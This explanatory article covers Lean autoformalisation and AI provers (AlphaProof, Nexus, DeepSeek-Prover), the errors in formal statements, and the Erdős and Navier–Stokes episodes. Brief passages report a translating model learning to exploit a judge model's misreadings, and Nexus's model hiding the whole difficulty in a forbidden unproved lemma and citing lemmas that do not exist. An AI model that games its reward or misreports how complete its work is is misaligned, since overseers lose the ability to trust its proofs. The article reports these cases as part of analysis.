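The hypothesis `h` makes every term of the sequence `f` smaller than the one before. A sequence of natural numbers that starts at `f 0` can fall at most `f 0` times before it reaches zero, so no such sequence exists. The hypothesis is therefore contradictory, and `f 0 = 17` follows from it, as would any other conclusion. An author thinking of real numbers could easily write this. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) describes a form of the same fault that is harder to see, where the contradictory assumptions are in variables declared before the theorem. Giving Lean an example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules the fault out. Failing to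 derive a contradiction is weaker evidence, since the contradiction may just be hard to find.

The last kind of mistake is a claim weaker than the intended one. Here is an attempt at the twin prime conjecture:

```
theorem weak_twins : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    n < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ q ≤ p + 2
```

The formal statement is meant to express that, above any number n, there are two different primes p and q at most 2 apart, but it allows p and q to be the same prime. The proof takes any prime above n and uses it for both, so it needs only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Adding the condition `p < q` would make the statement equivalent to the twin prime conjecture, which remains unproved.

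All of these statements are short and use only standard symbols. Research problems often need definitions that Mathlib lacks, and a mistake in any of these definitions changes the theorem. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting material that he thought belonged in Mathlib.

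### Who or what judges the meaning

The number of a model's translations that compile in Lean does not measure how many are faithful, because every example above compiles. Calculating an error rate for autoformalisation therefore also requires judging whether the translations preserve the intended meaning, and the rate's reliability depends on how that judgement is made.

The most direct check is for an expert to read the statement and its definitions. This is much less work than reading the proof, but the reader has to know both Lean and the subject. Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, contrasted a famous conjecture, which many people can examine over the years, with an arbitrary lemma in a new preprint. He wrote that the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the lemma in Lean matches the one in the paper, even with an honest and cooperative author. Elliot Glazer thought the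 best advice for such a referee was probably to consult a Lean expert.

Experts can use the kernel to help check a new definition by proving simple facts about it. For a definition of "even", they might prove that 4 is even and 3 is not. A definition that fails such a test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong in cases nobody thought to test.

Translating the formal statement back into English lets people who don't know Lean read it. Usually a language model translates it without seeing the original problem, and then a person or another model compares the translation with the original. This works well for finding a missing condition if the translation is literal. However, a model that recognises the twin prime conjecture in `weak_twins` may write "there are infinitely many twin primes", which leaves the mistake out of the translation. Conventions are a bigger problem. A literal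 translation of `minus_one` is "some natural number equals itself minus 1", which doesn't show that Lean's minus sign has a different meaning.

If a trusted formal version of the problem already exists, the kernel can do more of the work. Let `reference` be that version and `candidate` the new translation. One then looks for a proof of:

```
candidate ↔ reference
```

Proving a formal statement equivalent to a reference version shows only that both are true or both are false. Any two theorems already proved in Lean pass this test, because a proved theorem follows from any assumption. Since Anthropic's proof, Lean can establish that Fermat's Last Theorem holds if and only if 1 + 1 = 2, although neither is a translation of the other. The test is informative only if the proof of equivalence is restricted to simple steps, such as unfolding definitions and rearranging conditions, that could not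 prove either statement by themselves. Even then, failure is inconclusive, because the permitted steps may be too weak to prove two faithful versions equivalent. A person also has to write the reference, and Rute warns that reference files can themselves be wrong.

The easiest method is to ask a language model whether the formal and informal versions agree, as Davis's system did for the sum of two even numbers. This needs neither an expert nor a reference, and it works at any scale. But the judging model may misread the problem in the same way as the translating model, particularly if both learned from similar data. If a laboratory uses the judging model's approval as a reward, the translating model can learn to exploit those misreadings.

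Expert reading and tests of definitions rely on human judgement, a model judge uses a model's judgement instead, and back-translation usually needs both. If the formal statement is proved equivalent to a reference statement, the kernel checks that proof, but the method still relies on whoever wrote the reference to have stated it correctly.

### Why solved problems contain more errors

Even an accurate error rate can mislead if it covers all translations and not just the ones that a prover has solved. In an invented example, a model translates 100 open problems and gets 30 of them wrong. A judge catches 24 of the bad translations and mistakenly discards 7 of the good ones, which leaves 63 faithful statements and 6 unfaithful ones, an error rate of about 9%.

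Now an automatic prover tries all 69 statements. The faithful ones are hard, and it proves 5% of them, or about 3. It also proves about 3 of the unfaithful ones, which is half of them, because they are often trivial, like `weak_twins`. About half of the accepted proofs therefore prove the wrong statement, although the judge let through only 6 bad translations in 100. This share rises when the original problems are harder, because the prover solves fewer of the faithful versions and about as many of the unfaithful ones.

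A mistranslated statement matters less when the purpose is to generate practice problems, as with AlphaProof's formaliser, because a correct proof of it is still a correct proof. It matters a great deal when announcing a solution to an open problem. An unexpectedly short proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread the formal statement.

### Erdős problem 124

A website collects the hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told the Lean forum on 30 November that Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, had proved number 124 in Lean by itself. Forty-one minutes later Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". He said he had not read it carefully, but there seemed to be an issue with DeepMind's formal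 version.

The problem is about sums of powers. Choose some different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

```
1/(d₁ - 1) + 1/(d₂ - 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ - 1) ≥ 1
```

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 satisfy this, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Write out the powers of each, starting from 1, and combine them into one list in increasing order:

```
1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …
```

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from this list, using each entry at most once. A formal version has to treat the fractions in the condition as rational numbers. Division in ℕ would round them all down to 0, so nothing would satisfy the condition and the theorem would be vacuous.

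The answer to this form of the problem is yes, by a known result called Brown's criterion. If an increasing list of positive whole numbers starts with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list.

To apply the criterion, let x be any entry after the first. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power of d that is at least x. The smaller powers of d all come before x in the list, and their sum is

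```
1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹  =  (dᵐ - 1)/(d - 1)  ≥  (x - 1)/(d - 1)
```

Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least x - 1, because the fractions 1/(d - 1) add up to at least 1. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

This argument depends on having 1 in the list. The harder version excludes the small powers, so the powers of 3, 4 and 7 start at 3 or later and Brown's criterion does not apply. That version also needs the assumption that the bases have no common factor. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that the omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, applied Aristotle to the problem.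 Aristotle solved the weaker version within hours.

According to Mindplex, Alexeev had described the Lean statement as a faithful formalisation of a strengthened form of the website's conjecture. This is compatible with what Tao wrote. The argument above covers every positive whole number, which is more than the website's question required. The loophole was already in the English text, so someone comparing the Lean statement with the website line by line would have found nothing wrong. Finding the problem required checking Erdős's papers for the question he had in mind.

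Aristotle's proof was still useful, because it showed that the published question was easier than people had assumed. The episode is weak evidence that the program could solve a problem that experts had seriously tried and failed to solve.

Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* describes how Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a proof for Erdős problem 367 in two to three hours, but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits. Writing the statement by hand would not have prevented the trouble with problem 124, because the fault was in the source text.

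### What OpenAI formalised about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and outside force f, they are

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u  =  ν Δu - ∇p + f
           ∇ · u  =  0
```

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of the fluid, and the right side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in finite time.

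Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. It lists four statements, and proving any one of them is enough:

| | Infinite space | Space that repeats periodically |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, a smooth solution always exists | A | B |
| For some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution exists | C | D |

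OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes giving statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. One group of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found a proof of C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its speed becomes unbounded although its total energy stays finite.

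To get from this flow to statement C, we have to rule out other solutions. A smooth solution with the same force and bounded energy would have to agree with the vortex up to the moment of breakdown. But its speed would also have to stay finite at that moment, and the vortex's speed does not.

The code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* covers both C and D, for every positive viscosity. It also contains a theorem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. OpenAI's system found a smooth starting flow that develops a singularity under these equations with no outside force.

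Whether the formal Navier–Stokes theorem is faithful depends partly on how it treats the force f. Without restrictions on f, the problem is trivial. One can pick any incompressible flow whose speed grows without bound, substitute it into the first equation, and let f be whatever makes the two sides equal. That force normally becomes infinite along with the flow. The hard part, as OpenAI explains, is to make the enormous terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. A formal statement that required f to be smooth only before the moment of breakdown would leave out this difficulty and could be proved with a few lines of calculus.

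Statement C is a claim that no solutions exist, so an impossible condition in the definition of a solution would make it true for every force. One test of the definition is to prove in Lean that a fluid at rest with no force acting on it counts as a solution. Statement C also rules out only solutions whose energy stays bounded, which is a weaker claim than ruling out all smooth solutions. The formal version is right to include this condition because the official problem does too.

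### Which checkers accepted the proof

In Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura said that the proof has hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean and that it passed when members of the community checked it with programs they had written themselves. He did not name the programs. The official kernel also accepts the proof in the Lean Kernel Arena's tests, although Carneiro's checker wrongly rejects it. Those results date from late November, after Lean's developers had fixed the summer's kernel bugs. These checks largely address the suspicion of a commenter on Computational Complexity that an unchecked swarm of agents might have exploited a bug.

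OpenAI also provides instructions for checking the proofs with comparator. The challenge files are in OpenAI's own repository, so a successful run shows that the proof matches a statement the company supplied. Anyone unwilling to trust OpenAI's statement has to read the challenge files or write new ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, people still have to do the crucial part of verification, which is confirming that the Lean statement is equivalent to the intended one. The Computational Complexity reader who thought a miscoded statement was the more likely danger presumed that someone had already checked this one carefully, but didn't say who.

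### Whether it answers the original question

Most of the public argument was about the applied force. Superinteressante treated the proof's logic as settled but reported that mathematicians were debating whether the proof answers the original question. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, everything depends on whether a singularity produced under an applied force satisfies the Clay Institute's wording. The article takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company had doubts.

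OpenAI has the better case on the wording, because Statements C and D explicitly allow a smooth force. Fefferman, who wrote them, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. According to the same article, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method both competing teams used, had already produced singularities, but their force was not smooth, so their work did not meet the prize criteria. Fefferman's reaction is strong evidence about what the official problem permits, but it does not replace reading the Lean file.

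The decision about the prize is weak evidence either way. OpenAI states without qualification that the result resolves the prize problem, and says it published the result to report on its models' progress. The Next Web also supports its argument with a mistaken contrast, crediting the unforced Euler result to the competing pair, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. According to OpenAI, its own agents produced that result, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved the forced version.

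The critics have a point about the mathematics. Statement C is not the exact opposite of A, because A concerns a fluid with no outside force and C allows one. Both could be true, since a viscous fluid may always flow smoothly without an outside force and break down only under a carefully designed one. OpenAI's theorem therefore leaves the original question open for anyone who took it to be about a fluid with no outside force. A more careful formalisation would not change this, because the Lean theorem already matches the official wording as OpenAI describes it. The disagreement is over whether that wording captures what mathematicians wanted to know.

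## AlphaProof: training a prover on Lean's verdict

AlphaProof, the prover that Google DeepMind tested on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on about 80 million statements. A language model had translated them into Lean, and many of the translations were wrong. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof learned from them.

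### Proving as a game for one player

AlphaProof is based on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof replaces the board position with Lean's tactic state, the list of goals and hypotheses that Lean displays while someone writes a proof. A move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and either reports an error or returns the new state. A game starts with a theorem and ends when the program has a complete proof or has used up its computing budget.

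AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it applies. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so a state three tactics away from a finished proof has a return of −3.

Some tactics split a goal into subgoals, all of which must be proved to complete the proof. AlphaProof sets the return of a split to the lowest return among its subgoals, rather than their sum, so only the longest branch counts. If one subgoal needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the return is −5 rather than −8. Splitting eight tactics' worth of work into four and four gives a return of −4, while splitting it into one and seven gives −7. The rule therefore rewards the program for dividing goals evenly.

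A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the tactic state and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy proposes six tactics at a time. The value estimates the return, meaning how many tactics remain on the longest branch.

Counting tactics is a crude measure of difficulty, because a single tactic can do a great deal. Hubert and colleagues print a proof with only two tactics for a problem from the 2020 Olympiad. Given a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 with a + b + c + d = 1, the task is to show that

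```
(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ  <  1
```

The first tactic uses a Mathlib theorem about weighted averages, which implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². Replacing the product with this bound leaves only an inequality between polynomials. The second tactic, `nlinarith`, searches for proofs of such inequalities, and AlphaProof gave it four cubes, such as (a − b)³, as hints.

### Searching the tree

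AlphaProof searches a tree in which each node is a tactic state and each branch is a tactic. Each step of the search, called a simulation, follows a path from the theorem to an unexplored state. AlphaProof samples six tactics there, runs them in Lean, discards the ones that fail, and merges those that lead to the same state. The network estimates the value of the new state, and the program uses this estimate to update every state along the path.

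On the way down, the program picks the tactic with the highest score:

```
score = Q + c · P · √(visits to all tactics here) / (1 + visits to this tactic)
Q     = 0.99^(T − 1)
```

T is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof, including this one. Q is therefore 1 for a tactic that completes the proof and about 0.91 for one that starts a ten-tactic proof. The second term favours tactics that the program has rarely tried, and c controls how strongly. To get P, AlphaProof raises the policy's probability for the tactic to the power 1/200, which makes the values almost equal. P is only about 3% higher for a tactic with probability 0.5 than for one with probability 0.001. The policy therefore guides the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree.

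At a split goal, the program replaces Q with 1 − Q, which gives priority to the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. If that subgoal turns out to be unprovable, any work on the others is wasted. Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to a move, AlphaProof keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any state in it.

The search relies on two private axioms that must never appear in a finished proof. One is a version of `sorry` that temporarily closes the other subgoals while the program works on one of them. The other lets the program try to disprove a statement by replacing the goal with its negation:

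```
internal_true_if_false : (α → False) → α
```

This axiom is contradictory. If α is `False`, the hypothesis is trivially true and the axiom gives a proof of `False`, so a network that learned to cite it could prove anything. AlphaProof therefore runs the standard Lean program on every finished proof and disproof and confirms that each uses only the three standard axioms.

### Eighty million practice problems

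A prover needs a new statement for each attempt, unlike a chess program, which starts every game from the same position, and people had formalised far too few statements. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts wrote Lean versions of about 2,500 problems and explained their reasoning step by step for about 50 of them. The public Gemini model wrote similar explanations for the rest, which gave about 7,000 examples.

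The team then had the model translate problems that already had an expert translation. AlphaProof, on a small computing budget, tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the expert's, and the roughly 70,000 that succeeded became further training examples. The small budget makes it unlikely that AlphaProof could match two different hard theorems by proving each one separately, but it could still do this with easy theorems, so some of the 70,000 examples are probably unfaithful.

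A panel of about three Lean experts judged one translation for each of 100 competition problems. The formaliser correctly translated 60% of the 50 Olympiad problems and 64% of the 50 from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. With 50 problems in each set, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Accuracy on the Olympiad problems was 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory, but only 33.3% in combinatorics.

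These rates apply to a single translation that the system chose after checking the syntax, taking a majority vote among candidates and trying quick proofs and disproofs. They don't measure the share of faithful statements in the training set. For that set, the model translated about a million problems an average of 80 times each, which made it more likely that at least one version was right. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), compared with 80,000 for the main training run.

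### One training cycle

The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, and after that it began to learn from its own proofs.

For an example of one cycle, take the problem of proving that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive real number x. Suppose the formaliser leaves out the word "positive":

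```
theorem practice : ∀ x : ℝ, x + 1 / x ≥ 2
```

The statement is false, because x = −1 gives −2. Training on it could go as follows:

1. A program called the matchmaker selects the statement and decides at random, with equal odds, whether to have it proved or disproved. Here it chooses a disproof, with a budget of 250 simulations.
2. The Lean environment changes the goal to the negation, `∃ x : ℝ, x + 1 / x < 2`.
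3. One of many machines running in parallel, called actors, starts a search with the current network. The tactic `use 3` leads to the goal 3 + 1/3 < 2, which is a dead end. The tactic `use -1` leads to −1 + 1/(−1) < 2, and `norm_num`, a tactic for arithmetic, proves it.
4. Lean verifies the complete disproof.
5. The actor sends both successful steps to the learner, the program that updates the network. Each step consists of a state and the tactic that worked there. The returns are −2 for the first state and −1 for the second.
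6. The learner adjusts the network to make those tactics more likely in those states, and to bring its value estimates closer to −2 and −1.
7. The matchmaker retires the statement, because a disproved statement has nothing more to teach.

If the matchmaker had assigned a proof instead, the search would have failed. Failed attempts never reach the learner, but they affect the choice of later problems. The matchmaker gives full weight to new statements and to those the network solves only sometimes. A statement's weight falls to a tenth after eight attempts without success, and to a thousandth after twelve proofs in a row. Each recent failure also raises the statement's next search budget by 17%, up to 16,000 simulations.

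The policy learns by copying tactics from the accepted proofs that the search finds, so the training is a form of expert iteration. The reward of −1 per tactic affects the policy only indirectly, by training the value estimates that make the search favour short proofs.

The example also shows why an unfaithful statement can be useful. Lean checks the disproof against the statement as written, so the disproof is valid even though the translation is wrong, and the network learns to look for a counterexample among the negative numbers. If the network could only try to prove statements, every false one would waste computing time until the matchmaker stopped choosing it. Mistranslations with contradictory hypotheses may teach the network only to find the contradiction, although the matchmaker soon stops choosing such statements if their proofs are easy.

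As training went on, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of its practice statements, and its scores rose on competition problems it had not trained on. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, a share that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

### Training on variants of a single problem

When search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train further on that problem alone, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Using 791 examples of a problem paired with a variant, Gemini writes simpler versions of the target theorem, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Another program systematically alters the hypotheses and goals. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, in up to 15 rounds. This process produces hundreds of thousands of different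 statements related to one theorem.

A natural two-variable variant of the four-variable 2020 inequality is (a + 2b)aᵃbᵇ < 1 for a ≥ b > 0 with a + b = 1. The theorem about weighted averages works here too, so the network could find the idea there and then apply it to the full problem. A copy of the network trains on the variants and the target with the same cycle of matchmaker, actors and learner, until it proves the target or runs out of budget. The variants have to be valid Lean, but nobody needs to know whether they are true or faithful to an informal problem.

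The paper's main comparison varies how much computation AlphaProof spends on each problem. It uses two problem sets. One has 258 non-geometry problems from past Olympiads, which experts formalised, and the other has 189 Putnam problems.

| Method | Average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
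| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues conclude that test-time training solves problems out of reach for search alone. It solved more problems than search did, but 50 TPU-days is 100 times the largest search budget in the table. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours of TPU time, search gained about 4 points on the Olympiad problems for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, it would reach about 52% with 50 TPU-days and 56% with 500, close to the results for test-time training. Search may well level off before then, but these figures do not show how much better test-time training is than search with the same amount of computation.

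The gains also varied by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The formaliser was also weakest in combinatorics, so the prover may have had fewer good practice problems there, though the paper does not test this explanation. The paper reports that the quality and number of variants affect how well test-time training works, but none of the comparisons described here removes a single part of the design, such as disproofs or the rule for split goals.

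### The 2024 Olympiad

Scores on past problems may be too high because the network's pretraining text could have included informal solutions to them. The team removed Lean code from that text and filtered the material for translation to exclude problems that closely resembled the test problems. The 2024 Olympiad was a cleaner test because the team stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organisers released the problems.

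Lean experts translated the five problems outside geometry by hand. The judges had told the team that they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems, not translate them. One of the two combinatorics problems was so awkward to state that the experts' first attempts failed for a whole day. In a side experiment, the automatic formaliser correctly translated three problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve, so the manual translation probably made no difference to the score.

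Four of the five problems required an answer, such as all the functions with some property, as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

AlphaProof proved all three of these, two in algebra and one in number theory. They included problem 6, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days of test-time training, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Hubert and colleagues don't report how many chips these runs used.

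Mathlib lacked much of the geometry needed even to state typical Olympiad questions, so DeepMind gave the geometry problem to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds once it had the formal statement. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave all four solutions full marks. AlphaProof earned 21 points and AlphaGeometry 2 earned seven. Their total of 28 was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

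Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few university groups could afford this kind of training, and that running the system for days on one problem is inefficient. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of familiar concepts, while research often requires new ones.

### AlphaProof Nexus

By 2026 DeepMind was applying AlphaProof to research problems as part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that the system's most elaborate version proved 9 of 353 formal statements based on Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

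In Nexus, the general language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file that contains the target theorem and a `sorry`. Lean reports any errors after each edit, and the model tries again. In the full version, the model can also send individual gaps in the proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. AlphaProof runs here only as a fast search, without test-time training. The full version also has several copies of the model share a collection of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look.

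The 353 statements were all the Erdős problems in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection in early February 2026. The nine successes come from seven numbered problems. Two are variants of the listed question, and Erdős did not pose one of those variants. After each success, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. Aarhus University reports that its mathematician Gergely Bérczi, a co-author, helped validate the solutions.

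Two of the nine are parts of problem 12, which dates from 1970. The first part is to find an infinite set of whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones, and which always has at least some constant times √N elements up to N. Nexus built the set from widely spaced blocks. Each block has its own odd prime p, which divides every number in that block, while every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Suppose a is in one block and b and c are larger elements, at least one of them in a later block. Then b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by p, so a, which is a multiple of p, cannot divide it.

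If all three numbers are in the same block, b + c is more than 2a but less than 3a, because the largest number in a block is at most 1.1 times the smallest. So a cannot divide b + c. The published proof also ensures that no block contains three evenly spaced numbers, which is unnecessary because b and c are both larger than a. Lean confirms that a proof is valid without checking whether every part of it is needed.

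The achievement on problem 12 is smaller than its 56 years as an open question suggest. The answer to the second part implies the answer to the first, so the two results are not independent. A small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both questions, though this came to light only after the team published the proofs. A third part of the problem is still open.

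From 2,649 open OEIS conjectures, Gemini chose 500 that looked interesting and suitable for automatic proof, and translated them into Lean. The team later dropped eight because of a Lean update. To catch mistranslations, the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. The 44 successes include only conjectures that passed a manual review, which confirmed that the translation was right and that the conjecture had not been proved before.

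Proof attempts also exposed unclear wording. Erdős problem 125 concerns sums of two whole numbers, one written in base 3 and the other in base 4, both using only the digits 0 and 1. The question was whether these sums have positive density, roughly meaning that they make up more than a vanishing share of all whole numbers. Nexus first solved a version with the wrong definition of density. After the team corrected the statement to use lower density, Nexus solved that version too, proving that the sums do not have positive lower density.

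Most attempts failed, and the best unfinished proofs had two common faults. The model often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem and was left unproved with `sorry`, even when its instructions forbade this. It also cited supposedly known lemmas that turned out not to exist. Neither fault could lead to an accepted proof, because Nexus rejects any final file that still depends on `sorry`.

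Inference cost a few hundred dollars for each solved Erdős problem, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. The team also tested simpler versions of Nexus on the nine solved problems. The basic version, which has only Gemini and Lean's error messages, solved all nine when it had 100 attempts at each. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. The team chose these nine problems because the full version had already solved them, so the comparison favours that version and makes the basic one's result more impressive.

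AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine problems, with about 64 TPU-hours for each. That budget was larger than the largest search budget in the 2025 paper but far smaller than the one for test-time training. AlphaProof might therefore have done better with test-time training, its strongest method. The basic version also solved nothing when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models. Much of the success therefore came from the general language model, and Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the full version's remaining advantage may shrink as such models improve.

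## DeepSeek-Prover and later systems

AlphaProof runs Lean after every tactic. A second family of provers writes a whole proof before Lean checks it. Training such a model is simpler because there is no search tree to manage, but each attempt gives only one pass-or-fail result, so a proof with a single mistake scores zero, the same as one that is entirely wrong. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released three provers of this kind in 2024 and 2025, and much of the later work is aimed at getting more information out of each attempt.

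### Expert iteration on synthetic statements

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the first version in *DeepSeek-Prover*. They collected 869,659 school and university problems from the web. A 7-billion-parameter language model translated the problems into Lean and graded each translation, and the team discarded those graded "fair" or "poor". The model also tried to derive `False` from each statement's hypotheses, to catch contradictions. One translation assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, which fails for z = 1. After both filters, 712,073 statements remained, at least a fifth of which were still incorrect translations.

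To avoid wasting attempts on false statements, the team searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and stopped both searches as soon as Lean accepted either proof. They then trained the model on all the accepted proofs, including those of negations, and repeated the process with the improved model.

The team measured progress on miniF2F, a set of 488 formal competition problems, half of them reserved for testing. The measure was pass@128, the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of 128 attempts. Over five successive versions of the model, the test score rose from 34.0% to 39.3%, 41.4%, 45.1% and 46.3%. The score on the other half rose more, from 38.1% to 59.4%. The team had used problems from that half as examples for grading translations, which may have made the training data resemble them.

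Two further experiments tested how much the synthetic data contributed. A model trained only on Mathlib's proofs scored 31.2%, while one trained on the translated problems scored 42.6%. But the translated set contained 13 times as much text, so the difference could come from the amount of data as well as the kind. When the team varied only the amount, an eightyfold increase from 100,000 examples to eight million raised the score by 2.5 points, from 37.7% to 40.2%.

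Three months later, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) added reinforcement learning based on whether Lean accepted each proof, and a tree search with a bonus for exploring new routes. The system solved 63.5% of the miniF2F test problems, a record at the time. Reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little to this result. According to *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), the model solved 46.2% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 48% after it, with 32 attempts per problem. Adding the tree search raised the score to 55.0% in one setting, though with far more computation. Newer systems have long since passed all of these scores.

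### How a group of attempts changes the model

Many later provers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several proofs of the same theorem, and Lean gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each proof with the rest of its group:

```
advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation
```

Suppose Lean accepts 2 of 8 attempts. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

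```
accepted proof:  (1 − 0.25) / 0.433  ≈  +1.73
rejected proof:  (0 − 0.25) / 0.433  ≈  −0.58
```

The update makes every token of the two accepted proofs more likely and every token of the six rejected ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The total weight is the same in each direction, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.5. A method called clipping limits the size of each update. With a 20% limit, for instance, a token that had a probability of 10% gains nothing further once it reaches 12%. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for differing too much from an earlier copy of itself.

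Because the advantage is relative, the same accepted proof counts for more on a hard theorem than on an easy one:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted proof | Advantage of a rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The verdicts then produce no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the network, and the computing time is wasted.

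Such groups are common when the problems are too hard or too easy for the model. If a model proves a theorem on 1% of its attempts, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. With 32 attempts, the figure is still 72%. If the model proves a theorem on 99% of its attempts, just as many groups are wasted because every attempt succeeds. Developers therefore have to keep choosing new problems as the model improves, so that it solves them only sometimes, as AlphaProof's matchmaker does.

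### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

One way to make a hard theorem more manageable is to break it up. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, discuss each theorem in ordinary language and then write an outline in Lean. A small outline of this kind might be:

```
theorem three_squares (a b c : ℝ) :
    a*b + b*c + c*a ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 := by
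  have h1 : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 2*b*c ≤ b^2 + c^2 := by sorry
  have h3 : 2*c*a ≤ c^2 + a^2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

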